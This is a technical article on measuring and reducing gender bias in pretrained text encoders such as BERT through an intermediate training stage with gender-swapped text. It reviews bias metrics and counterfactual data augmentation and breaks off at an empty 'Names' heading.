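# Reducing gender bias in pretrained text encoders with an intermediate training stage

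## Gender bias in text encoders and the idea of an extra training stage

A text encoder is a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Other software uses these vectors, for instance to sort documents by topic or find the passage that answers a query. An encoder learns statistical patterns from its training text, including how often women and men appear in which roles, and these patterns can affect its output where gender should make no difference. One remedy is to train a finished encoder a little further, on text in which women and men appear in the same contexts, before anyone adapts it to a particular task. He, Xia and colleagues (2022) call this "intermediate pre-training" in *MABEL*, or intermediate training for short.

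### Learning from hidden words

The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. BERT splits a sentence such as "The surgeon washed her hands before the operation" into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller of the two original versions and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, on both sides. The final vector for "surgeon" therefore depends partly on "her" and would be different if the sentence had "his" instead. Decoders, the models behind chatbots, use only the tokens that come before each token. This suits writing text word by word, but the vector for "surgeon" would contain no information about the "her" that follows.

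Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by masked language modelling, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that needs no human labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, then replaced 80% of these with a marker that stands for a blank, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. They didn't use the marker for every chosen token because it never occurs in the texts that the model handles later. For each chosen position, the model outputs a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, −log *P*(original token).

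This objective is enough to produce gender bias without anybody intending it. Suppose that in the training text the blank in "The surgeon washed ___ hands before the operation" holds "his" in a share *q* of cases and "her" in the rest, and that nothing else in the context settles the matter. If the model gives "his" the probability *p* and "her" the probability 1 − *p*, its average loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

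which is lowest at *p* = *q*. If nine in ten of those sentences are about men, the best possible prediction is 90% "his". Real training is messier, since the same weights serve every sentence and an association formed in one context spills into others. The direction of the pressure is the same, though. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, give the corresponding account for "nurse": if the word appears mostly with female pronouns and names, a model may tie nursing to women.

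*q* also describes sentences about surgeons rather than surgeons themselves. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe "reporting bias", the gap between how often texts mention a situation and how often it occurs, and note that available texts mainly discuss and quote men. An encoder could therefore reproduce its corpus perfectly and still give the wrong share of women in an operating theatre.

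### Pretraining, intermediate training, fine-tuning

The long first stage is pretraining, which produces a general-purpose encoder not yet trained for a particular task. Devlin and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained encoder to a specific task. An engineer replaces the layer that predicts hidden words with a new output layer, then trains the whole network on labelled examples of the task. The task might be to name a person's occupation from a short biography, or to decide whether "her" in the surgeon sentence refers to the surgeon or to someone mentioned earlier. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning takes an hour or less on a single cloud TPU, a Google chip for machine learning, for any result in their paper. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, and all the copies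 start from the same pretrained weights.

Intermediate training sits between the two. It starts from the published weights and uses no labels from the eventual task. In its simplest form, it keeps the masked-word exercise but adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. The training text then contains "The surgeon washed her hands" as often as "The surgeon washed his hands". In the formula above, *q* becomes one half, and so does the best value of *p*. This stage can use much less text than pretraining; He and colleagues, who use a different training objective, needed about 134,000 sentences.

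Encoders remain in heavy use because they are cheap to run over large volumes of text, although chatbots have drawn most of the public attention since 2022. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes encoders as the backbone of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before a chatbot answers. It also mentions their use in filtering training data for larger models and in reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that encoders outperformed decoders of similar size on classification and retrieval. Older encoders are still in use too. Hugging Face's *BERT community* page, on the site that hosts the original BERT files, shows 41.8 million downloads for the most popular version. Newer designs exist, but the work on intermediate training has mostly used BERT and two close successors, RoBERTa (the same design with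 more training data) and ALBERT (a smaller model whose layers share their weights).

An encoder's associations could matter in these uses. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) gives the example of a system that searches résumés for a vacancy. If the vectors encode gender and the ranking depends on it, a female surgeon may rank below an equally qualified male colleague.

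### What counts as gender bias

Hugging Face's documentation page *BERT base model (cased)* illustrates gender bias with the model's completions for two sentences that differ in one word. The five most likely completions for "The man worked as a ___" are lawyer, waiter, cop, detective and doctor. For "The woman worked as a ___" they are nurse, waitress, maid, housekeeper and cook. The predictions for the woman are also concentrated on fewer jobs, with the top five making up about 45% of the total probability, compared with 18% for the man.

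Not everything in those lists is bias. "Waitress" means a woman, so an encoder that didn't connect the two would have missed part of the word's meaning. The problem is with words like "nurse", whose meaning doesn't include gender. Stańczak and Augenstein report that gender bias in society is commonly defined as systematic, unequal treatment on the basis of gender. Research on encoders uses the term in a more limited sense, for vectors or predictions that depend on gender when the meaning of the words does not call for it.

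Researchers disagree about what counts as gender bias in an encoder. Hossain and colleagues look for a gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" next to an occupation. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count an encoder as biased if gender is markedly easier to extract from its vectors than from those of the same network with random weights. Under this definition, the trace of "her" in the vector for "surgeon" is evidence of bias even if no decision depends on it. That seems too strict for tasks such as resolving pronouns, where a system needs to register that "her" is feminine, but it makes more sense for ranking résumés.

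All of these statements describe statistical associations, and to call one harmful is to make a further claim about what happens to people. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, use a taxonomy with two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups, as with the badly ranked résumé. Representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light or fails to recognise that it exists. A translation program that turned the surgeon's "her" into "his" would do representational harm even if nobody lost a job as a result. Their extended version of the taxonomy has a separate heading, "questionable correlations", for papers concerned only with a link between a system's behaviour and language typical of some group.

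A survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about vectors for words or sentences, found a mismatch between the papers' motives and their methods. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers about vectors were especially likely to cite downstream harm, usually in résumé filtering, as justification without measuring it. Much of the case for intermediate training depends on whether an encoder's associations reach the systems that make hiring decisions, which is an empirical question.

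Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) responded to this criticism in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* by writing "gendered correlations" and avoiding "gender bias" and "fairness" except when describing earlier work. They considered societal bias nuanced, subjective and specific to a culture, whereas they had studied only associations inside a model. The narrower term is also useful because a correlation can be a plain technical fault. If a program fails to connect "her" with "the surgeon" because surgeons in its training text were men, that is an error, and one needs no theory of fairness to want it fixed. Most later papers have nevertheless gone back to "gender bias", often for the same measurements.

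Like nearly everyone else in the field, Webster and colleagues study binary gender, and they say so openly. In their survey of 304 papers, Stańczak and Augenstein list this binary treatment as the first of four core limitations of the field and warn that it can lead to misgendering and the erasure of non-binary people. Intermediate training has this limitation built in, because swapping words requires each one to have a single opposite. "The surgeon washed her hands" becomes "The surgeon washed his hands", but "their hands" is not covered unless someone adds neutral terms to the word list. After this training, an encoder can be perfectly balanced between "he" and "she" and still handle "they" badly.

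### From word vectors to an extra training stage

Attempts to remove gender from vectors are older than BERT. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) gave each word one fixed vector, so that "surgeon" had the same numbers in every sentence. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that such vectors reflect gender stereotypes and proposed a geometric repair. The idea is to estimate a direction *g*, of length one, along which "he" and "she" differ, and to subtract from the vector *v* of a neutral word whatever part of it lies along that direction:

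*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*.

Afterwards "surgeon" has no component along *g*. But in 2019 Gonen and Goldberg found that words with the same stereotype still clustered together after the repair, so gender information remained in the other dimensions.

In 2018, ELMo and then BERT computed a new vector for a word in each sentence where it appeared. There was no longer a fixed table of vectors to correct, and researchers turned to the training that produces the vectors. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues added gender-swapped text to the training data of a pronoun-resolution system built on ELMo. A year later, Webster and colleagues applied gender swapping to the training of the encoder itself, both from scratch and in an additional phase on public models.

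Pretraining from scratch on balanced text is the cleanest option in principle, since the model never learns the unwanted association, but it takes much more computation than further training of an existing model. Webster and colleagues pretrained the larger BERT model this way for a million steps, which took 36 hours on a large array of TPUs. For a different remedy, they trained the public model for an additional 100,000 steps, which took three and a half hours on the same hardware. The difference matters more as corpora grow. Park and colleagues trained their 2026 encoders on 2 trillion tokens, whereas BERT's corpus had 3.3 billion words.

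Projection, the subtraction described above, has been adapted for contextual encoders and takes far less compute than any retraining. But these versions have to estimate the gender direction from a sample of sentences, and some use only the pair "he" and "she". The objection from 2019 still applies, because removing one direction doesn't remove gender information that lies elsewhere.

A third group of methods removes gender information during fine-tuning. In adversarial training, for example, a second classifier predicts gender from the vectors, and the encoder is penalised whenever the prediction is correct. He and colleagues call such methods task-specific, in contrast to task-agnostic methods, which reduce bias in the encoder before anyone has chosen a task. A task-specific method can target the exact decision that matters, but it usually needs task data with a gender label on each example,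 which many organisations do not have and some may not want to collect. The work must also be repeated for every new task.

### Debias once, reuse many times

Intermediate training is task-agnostic, and it is appealing mainly because one group's work can serve many others. Thousands of teams fine-tune the same few encoders. If one group reduces the bias in an encoder and publishes the weights, everyone downstream can fine-tune it in the ordinary way, without gender labels or special expertise. Webster and colleagues hoped that developers could "mitigate once" and carry the improvement into any number of tasks. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested the same idea in a two-stage experiment, though with labelled tasks instead of masked words in the upstream stage. The experiment reduced the bias upstream, then fine-tuned on a new task with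 no further precautions to see whether the final system was less biased.

There are two reasons to doubt that it works. First, fine-tuning normally updates every weight in the network, and the new data may contain the old pattern. If most of the surgeons in a set of biographies are men, gender helps to predict the label, and the argument about *p* and *q* applies again with the *q* of the new data. Second, intermediate training with masked words acts directly on the predictions for those words, but fine-tuning discards the layer that makes them. An encoder could give "his" and "her" equal probability in the surgeon sentence and still produce vectors from which a new output layer can easily recover gender.

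On the other hand, fine-tuning is short and starts from the repaired weights, so it may not change them much. Doubts about whether the repair survives fine-tuning also apply to the original bias. According to Hugging Face's documentation for BERT, the bias in the model's completions will affect every fine-tuned version of it. If that is right, what an encoder learns before fine-tuning persists, and a repair made at that stage has a fair chance of persisting too. If fine-tuning overwrites the repair, it may well overwrite much of the original bias, in which case the encoder's associations were less of a threat to begin with.

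## Tests of gender bias, in the encoder and in the tasks built on it

To find out whether a reduction in bias lasts through fine-tuning, researchers need to measure bias before and after it. An intrinsic measure scores the encoder itself, using its vectors or the words it predicts for a blank. A downstream measure scores the predictions of a system fine-tuned for a task. He and colleagues note that intrinsic measures are popular because they take less time and computing, but that downstream measures are easier to interpret.

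The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic tests has moved over the years. According to *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024), "intrinsic" at first covered only scores computed from vectors. It later included scores based on word probabilities, and some researchers now place the boundary at fine-tuning. That definition suits intermediate training, because fine-tuning is the point at which one group passes the debiased encoder on for others to use.

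### Comparing vectors

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, extends a 2017 test for fixed word vectors called WEAT. It takes two sets of gendered words, for instance *A* = {man, he, him} and *B* = {woman, she, her}, and two sets of concept words, for instance *X* = {work, office, profession} and *Y* = {family, child, parent}. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into a bland sentence such as "This is a ___" and took the encoder's vector for the whole sentence. They compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept word *w* gets the score

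*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*,

which is positive for "office" if its vector lies closer to the male words. The effect size, defined as in the original word test, is

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together).

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran six gender versions of SEAT on BERT. Four gave significant effects between 0.78 and 0.94, and the other two gave 0.09 and −0.12. Papers usually report the mean of the absolute values, here 0.62, which does not show that two of the six effects were close to zero.

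May and colleagues worried that the bland sentences in their own test may carry more meaning than intended, and that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for sentence vectors, in which case SEAT results may not carry over to applications. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. SEAT effects were often positive in one run and negative in another. Even for a single network, the result often depended on whether they used the sentence's vector or the vectors of the words in it. They suspect the cause is that pretraining rewards correct predictions but barely constrains the directions of the vectors. Reasons like these led He and colleagues to keep SEAT out of their main results.

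### Comparing predictions for a blank

An encoder's word predictions are what pretraining optimises, so they are a more natural thing to score. BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor", according to Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. Part of that may have nothing to do with doctors, since "he" is a common word at the start of a sentence. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this in two steps. They take the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer", then blank out "programmer" as well and take the probability of "he" again. The log of the first divided by the second is the association between "he" and "programmer". Subtracting the same quantity for "she" gives the log probability bias score, which can be rearranged as

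log [*P*(he | programmer) / *P*(she | programmer)] − log [*P*(he) / *P*(she)],

where the last two probabilities come from the sentence with both words blanked. The score therefore measures how far the word "programmer" shifts the odds. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which builds an effect size like SEAT's from these associations, credits Kurita and colleagues with finding significant bias in BERT where the cosine test on its final-layer vectors had found none.

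Hossain and colleagues proposed a simpler relative in 2025, the mean absolute log of ratio, or MALoR. It leaves out the correction and averages over 60 occupations and 51 sentence frames, such as "___ dreams of being a good surgeon":

MALoR = (1/60) Σ over occupations | (1/51) Σ over frames log₂ [*P*(he) / *P*(she)] |.

Because the logarithm has base 2, raising 2 to the power of the score gives the odds. BERT's smaller version scores 1.27, so for a typical occupation one pronoun is about 2.4 times as likely as the other. Hossain and colleagues report a score of 0.08 after intermediate training, which means odds of about 1.06 to 1. Taking the absolute value stops a lean towards "she" for nurses from cancelling a lean towards "he" for surgeons. But this step comes after averaging over frames, so an occupation counts as balanced if "he" is four times as likely as "she" in half of the frames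 and a quarter as likely in the rest.

The score depends heavily on which pronouns are compared. With "his" and "her" in place of "he" and "she", the same BERT model scores 2.51, or 5.7 to 1. The larger ALBERT model looks nearly balanced on "he" and "she" at 0.25 (1.2 to 1) but heavily skewed on "his" and "her" at 2.255 (4.8 to 1). Hossain and colleagues say that using many frames protects against accidents of wording, but the frames printed in the body of their paper all describe ambitions, such as dreaming of being a surgeon, being determined to be one or having thought of becoming one. Averaging over such near-paraphrases reveals little about how the encoder would fill "The surgeon washed ___ hands". *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own template test, in which researchers chose the word lists and the surrounding words influenced the probabilities.

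RoBERTa and ALBERT split many occupations and first names into several tokens, which distorts the bias scores or makes them impossible to compute. Hossain and colleagues could not run the version of their test that uses men's and women's names on either model.

All of these tests require the researcher to choose the associations in advance. Webster and colleagues designed DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", to find associations that nobody had listed. They fill the first slot of a sentence such as "___ studied ___ at college" with a name that belongs to one gender in over 80% of US records, and record the encoder's three most probable words for the second slot. They repeat this for every name on their list, then use a χ² test to find words that appear significantly more often for one gender, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many comparisons. The score is the number of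 such words per sentence template. The smaller version of BERT scores 3.7 with names and 0.8 with nouns such as "the poetess". When Webster and colleagues sorted the names and nouns into random groups instead, the score was never above 0.1, so chance does not explain the 3.7. The test regularly identified "art" and "music" as gendered subjects of study.

DisCo misses some differences, though. If "music" is among the top three predictions after both Maria and Robert, DisCo records no difference, even if the word's probability is 60% after Maria and 20% after Robert. The score also counts significant results, so a longer list of names can raise it even if the encoder hasn't changed.

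### Choosing between a stereotype and its opposite

The two most common benchmarks use sentences that crowdworkers wrote. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, asked workers in the United States for a sentence with a blank and three ways to fill it. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype, "determined" as the anti-stereotype and "fish" as the unrelated option. An encoder "prefers" whichever option it gives the higher probability, and two percentages follow from that:

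- the stereotype score (SS) is the share of items on which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, with 50 as the ideal;
- the language modelling score (LM) is the share of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, with 100 as the ideal.

The second score is there because a model that picks at random gets a perfect 50 on the first. As Meade and colleagues warn, an encoder can improve its stereotype score just by becoming worse at language. He and colleagues came across a case of this when they rebuilt an earlier debiasing method and found a stereotype score of 50.93 with a language modelling score of 44.85, worse than chance. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores into one:

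ICAT = LM × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

An ideal model gets an ICAT score of 100, a random one 50, and a model that always picks the stereotype 0. BERT gets 66.86 on the gender items, with a language modelling score of 84.17 and a stereotype score of 60.28. ICAT distinguishes a random model from an ideal one, but it can rise without any reduction in bias. If BERT's language modelling score rose to 90 and its stereotype score stayed the same, its ICAT score would rise to 71.5, and a table of ICAT scores would appear to show less bias.

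CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, has no unrelated option. Each item is a pair of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention. In one of the gender pairs, the sentence is about an important discovery, "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its partner has "male" instead. The authors wanted to avoid rewarding a word for being common, so they score only the words that the two sentences share. They hide these words one at a time and add up the log probabilities:

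score(*S*) = Σ log *P*(shared word | all the other words in *S*).

The result is again the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher.

Meade and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of the words that differ, here "female" and "male", because they argued that sums of this kind depend on how well a model's probabilities are calibrated. Their change brings back the problem Nangia and colleagues tried to avoid. An encoder may give "female astrophysicist" the higher probability because writers tend to mention an astrophysicist's sex only when she is a woman, whatever the rest of the sentence implies. For BERT the two rules happen to give similar gender scores, 58.0 and 57.25, but comparisons between papers are reliable only if both used the same rule.

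Neither benchmark accounts for the size of a preference, so a split of 51 to 49 between the two options counts as much as one of 99 to 1. A score of 50 can also hide strong stereotypes on half the items and equally strong anti-stereotypes on the other half. Nangia and colleagues suggest also looking at the margins, which should cluster around zero in an unbiased model.

### Three pairs out of 262

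CrowS-Pairs contains 262 gender pairs, so each pair counts for 0.38 percentage points. Meade and colleagues report a gender score of 57.25 for BERT and 56.11 for a BERT they trained further with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. Those scores correspond to 150 and 147 pairs, an improvement of three pairs. Although He and colleagues give the size of the set as 266, no whole number of pairs out of 266 comes to 57.25%.

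A net change of three pairs is weak evidence. If only three pairs changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would change in the desired direction one time in eight. If more pairs changed and most of the changes cancelled out, the evidence is even weaker. BERT's own score is not very precise either, because with 262 items, a 95% confidence interval around 57.25 runs from about 51 to 63.

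That interval covers only the variation due to which items are in the test. Aribandi and colleagues measured how much the scores vary between their five pretraining runs. For the smaller BERT, the CrowS-Pairs gender score was 58.2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, which is more than twice the CDA improvement. StereoSet's gender score varied less, at 59.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. On many items, three of the five models preferred one option and two the other. Yet the same models performed almost identically once fine-tuned. On sentiment classification, for example, their accuracy was 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3.

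This variation matters for the broader claim that a method works on BERT in general. Aribandi and colleagues advise limiting conclusions to the set of weights tested. The variation does not directly affect a before-and-after comparison of one published encoder, because both scores come from the same pretraining run.

Averaging over more runs would not correct for faulty test items. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) catalogued such faults. Delobelle et al. cite it for ambiguities, assumptions and data problems in StereoSet, and for quality problems in CrowS-Pairs. He et al. cite it for the point that these benchmarks and WinoBias lack an explicit definition of what counts as stereotypical.

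Some of the examples that Nangia and colleagues use to introduce their dataset have faults. One pair contrasts "People from the Middle East" with "People from the Canada", and an encoder may favour the first simply because the second is ungrammatical. A pair about disability contrasts mentally ill people with white people, which changes two things at once. StereoSet's item about girls has a milder wording fault, since most people would write "softer" rather than "more soft".

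It is also unclear whether preferring a stereotype amounts to bias. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tests chatbots on the original StereoSet items, adding a place, a year and a style of speech, and asks which option "most people would consider typical". The paper concedes that a sceptic could say this tests whether a model knows stereotypes, not whether it acts on them. The same objection applies to encoders, since a high probability for "soft" may reflect only how often people write such sentences. It does not show how a fine-tuned system will treat a woman's résumé.

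### Testing the fine-tuned system

Bias in Bios comes closest to that résumé. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected biographies from the web in 2019 and labelled each with the person's occupation, which the fine-tuned system has to predict. For occupation *y*, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in *y* whom the system labels correctly, and the gap is

Gap(*y*) = TPR of men in *y* − TPR of women in *y*.

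If the system recognises 80% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons is 20 points.

Papers summarise these gaps in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions. The simplest is one gap for all biographies together. He and colleagues found that a fine-tuned BERT labelled 84.69% of men and 83.50% of women correctly, a difference of only 1.2 points. They also report the root mean square over the *K* occupations,

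RMS = √[(1/*K*) Σ Gap(*y*)²],

which was 0.144, or about 14 points. The overall figure is small because gaps that favour men in some occupations cancel gaps that favour women in others. Squaring prevents this, but it also means that chance differences add up. An occupation with few women in the test data will show some gap even if the system treats everyone alike, so the RMS will hardly ever reach zero in practice.

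Webster and colleagues plot each occupation's gap against its gender balance in the training data and report the slope of the best-fitting line. For the larger BERT the slope is 0.29, so the gap shifts by about 23 points in a gender's favour between an occupation where that gender makes up 10% of people and one where it makes up 90%. The slope measures only the harm to people in occupations where their gender is rare. If a system recognised women 10 points less often than men in every occupation, the line would be flat and the slope would not reflect that bias.

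The next two tests involve working out whom a pronoun refers to. In WinoBias, a typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and its partner has "she" instead of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. The test measures bias as the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. F1 combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links that it finds. Type 1 sentences, like this one, require knowledge of the world, while in type 2 the grammar determines the answer. (He et al. describe the two types the other way round.) A fine-tuned BERT scored 86.6 on stereotypical and 54.0 on anti-stereotypical sentences of type 1, but 94.7 and 82.2 on type 2. These scores are consistent with a system that relies on stereotypes when it has little other information.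 A system that guessed at random would show no difference, so the F1 scores themselves must be reported too.

Winogender uses similar sentences with one occupation in each and includes a neutral pronoun. Webster and colleagues report the correlation, *r*, between how likely the system is to link "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation according to US employment statistics. The smaller and larger ALBERT models both had an F1 of 0.92 on ordinary pronoun resolution, but their correlations were 0.28 and 0.50, so standard accuracy figures do not reveal this bias. For this test, they kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the results do not show how full fine-tuning would affect a reduction in the encoder's bias.

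Webster and colleagues built the gendered STS-B test from STS-B, a standard task in which a system rates how similar two sentences are. They took sentences from its test set that start with "A man" or "A woman" and made pairs from them. For example, "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" are each paired with "A nurse is walking". The system should rate both pairs the same. The score is the correlation between the difference in ratings and the share of women in the occupation, and for the larger BERT it is 0.56.

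A drawback of using correlation to measure improvement is that it does not depend on the size of the differences. If intermediate training halved every difference in the ratings, *r* would not change. Webster and colleagues had a similar problem with Bias in Bios, where the correlation stayed near 0.7 from model to model, so they switched to the slope.

Bias-NLI tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). From "The nurse ate a bagel" it does not follow that "The woman ate a bagel", nor is there a contradiction, so the right answer is neutral, as it is for every pair in the test. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) defines three scores for *M* pairs, where *nᵢ* is the probability that the system gives to "neutral" for pair *i*:

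- net neutral is the average, (1/*M*) Σ *nᵢ*;
- fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer;
- the threshold score is the share of pairs with *nᵢ* above a chosen value, 0.5 or 0.7.

In He and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned BERT had a net neutral score of 0.799 and a fraction neutral of 0.879. A system that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect 1 on all three measures but be useless for inference. The scores also don't compare women with men. A system that wrongly concluded from the nurse sentence that a woman ate the bagel, and just as readily that a man did, would lose points for poor reasoning even though it treated both genders the same.

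Downstream tests can also be unrealistic. Lum and colleagues use "trick tests" to mean evaluations with contrived scenarios that serve more to provoke biased output than to test performance in a real setting. Most of the tests in this group fit that description. Bias in Bios is the exception in its material, since it uses biographies that people wrote for their own purposes.

### What a perfect score means

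| Measure | Score when it finds no bias | What that score means |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0 | On average, one set of concept words is no closer to the male words than the other set is |
| Log probability bias score | 0 | Naming the occupation does not change the odds of "he" against "she" |
| MALoR | 0 | "He" and "she" have equal odds for every occupation, averaged over the sentence frames |
| DisCo | 0 | No word is in the top three significantly more often for one gender |
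| StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | 50 | The stereotype wins as often as it loses |
| Bias in Bios, RMS | 0 | In every occupation, the system recognises men and women equally often |
| Bias in Bios, slope | 0 | The gap does not grow with the occupation's gender imbalance |
| WinoBias | 0 | Performance is equal with and against the stereotype |
| Winogender, gendered STS-B | 0 | The system's lean has no linear relation to employment statistics |
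| Bias-NLI | 1 | The system gives the neutral answer every time, with full confidence for net neutral |

Meade and colleagues point out that StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. The perfect scores in the table also stand for different goals, so an encoder can reach one while missing another. For example, an encoder might give "he" twice the probability of "she" for every occupation, and also when the occupation is blank. Its MALoR would be 1, whereas equal odds would give 0. But its log probability bias score would be zero for every occupation, and its lean towards "he" would have no relation to employment statistics.

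Equal odds are also a choice about how an encoder should behave rather than a description of the world. An encoder whose probabilities matched the real share of women in each occupation would do badly on MALoR and have a correlation close to 1. Masked-word training on gender-swapped text directly targets equal odds, so a low MALoR afterwards mostly confirms that the training met its objective.

A model can be equally accurate for women and men and still use gender, which is sometimes evidence for the right answer, as in resolving pronouns. Equal accuracy also preserves any imbalance between the numbers of women and men. If a database lists 80 male and 20 female surgeons and a search finds 90% of each group, it returns 72 men and 18 women. The true positive rate gap is zero, but the results are still 80% men, so they don't give an employer a balanced shortlist.

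## Making the balanced text

Text in which surgeons are "she" as often as "he" is hard to find, so researchers usually make it out of ordinary text. An engineer chooses a corpus and a list of gendered word pairs, finds the sentences that contain a listed word, and writes a copy of each with every listed word replaced by its partner. The last decision is whether to train on the originals as well as the copies. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the procedure counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). If *c*(*x*) is the swapped version of a text *x*, CDA turns the dataset *D* into

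*D* ∪ {*c*(*x*) : *x* in *D*}.

When the data have labels, each copy keeps the label of its original. Most sentences stay the same because they contain no gendered words. In the Wikipedia text that Lu and colleagues used for one experiment, about 7,600 of 36,700 sentences contained a gendered word.

### Swapping one sentence

For the sentence "Maria, a surgeon, washed her hands while her mother watched her," the correct gender-swapped copy is "Robert, a surgeon, washed his hands while his father watched him."

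A program that always replaces "her" with "his" would turn "her father watched her" into "his father watched his". Lu and colleagues avoid this with part-of-speech tags, which distinguish the possessive "her" (replaced by "his") from the object "her" (replaced by "him"). Swapping in the other direction has a similar problem, since "his" becomes "her" before a noun but "hers" when it stands alone.

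Names are harder to handle. If "Maria" is not on the swap list, the copy begins "Maria, a surgeon, washed his hands". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, which also keeps "Queen Elizabeth" from becoming "King Elizabeth". Under that rule the copy reads "Maria, a surgeon, washed her hands while her father watched her". This is grammatical, but only the onlooker's gender has changed, so the surgeon is still a woman.

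Some swaps produce grammatical but false sentences. In an example from *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022), Queen Victoria becomes "King Victor", who never existed. Other swaps produce statements that are odd but not false, such as a man with a uterus, because words for body parts have no partner on the list. Qian and colleagues kept these examples, which they report are rare, to include transgender people. They accept false history in order to break statistical associations, but warn against using the method on data for tasks where facts matter, such as detecting misinformation.

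### What swapping does to the counts

Suppose "doctor" occurs with "he" in 80 sentences and with "she" in 20. Swapping the pronouns produces 80 copies with "she" and 20 with "he." Two-sided CDA trains on both the originals and the copies, while one-sided CDA trains only on the copies.

| Training text | With "he" | With "she" | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Two-sided CDA | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 | 50% |
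| One-sided CDA | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Substitution in a random half of documents | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% |

If the original share of "he" is *q*, two-sided CDA changes it to (*q* + 1 − *q*)/2, which is always one half, and one-sided CDA changes it to 1 − *q*, reversing the association. The reversed text can offset the original proportions, which the encoder learned during pretraining. But the loss on that text is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 1 − *q*, so enough training would push the encoder past equal odds, and Webster and colleagues did observe over-correction. With two-sided CDA, the loss is lowest at equal odds however long the training lasts.

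The last row of the table is a variant from Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*. They disliked the duplication in two-sided CDA because, unlike in natural text, almost every word occurs an even number of times and hardly any word occurs just once. Their method, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each document with probability one half and keeps only one version of the document. The corpus stays the same size, but the balance holds only on average. If the 100 doctor sentences come from 100 different documents, the number with "he" has a standard deviation of 5 around 50. If they come from ten biographies with ten sentences each, the standard deviation is about 16. This variation hardly matters for common words in a large corpus, but it could matter for rare occupations in a small one.

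The swap covers whole documents so that each one stays consistent. In "The doctor said he had lost his keys", both pronouns change together. After two-sided CDA, the corpus has 100 sentences of the form "he … his" and 100 of the form "she … her", but none that mix the two for the same doctor. If both pronouns are hidden, the best prediction for the first is an even split between "he" and "she", but if "she" is visible, the best prediction for the second is "her", with a probability close to 1. To make that prediction, the encoder has to represent the gender of "she" and use it to fill the blank.

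Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removes the evidence that links gender to "doctor" but keeps the evidence that links one gendered word to another. It doesn't teach an encoder to ignore gender, and nothing in the balanced text discourages the encoder from keeping a trace of "she" in the vector for "doctor".

### Names

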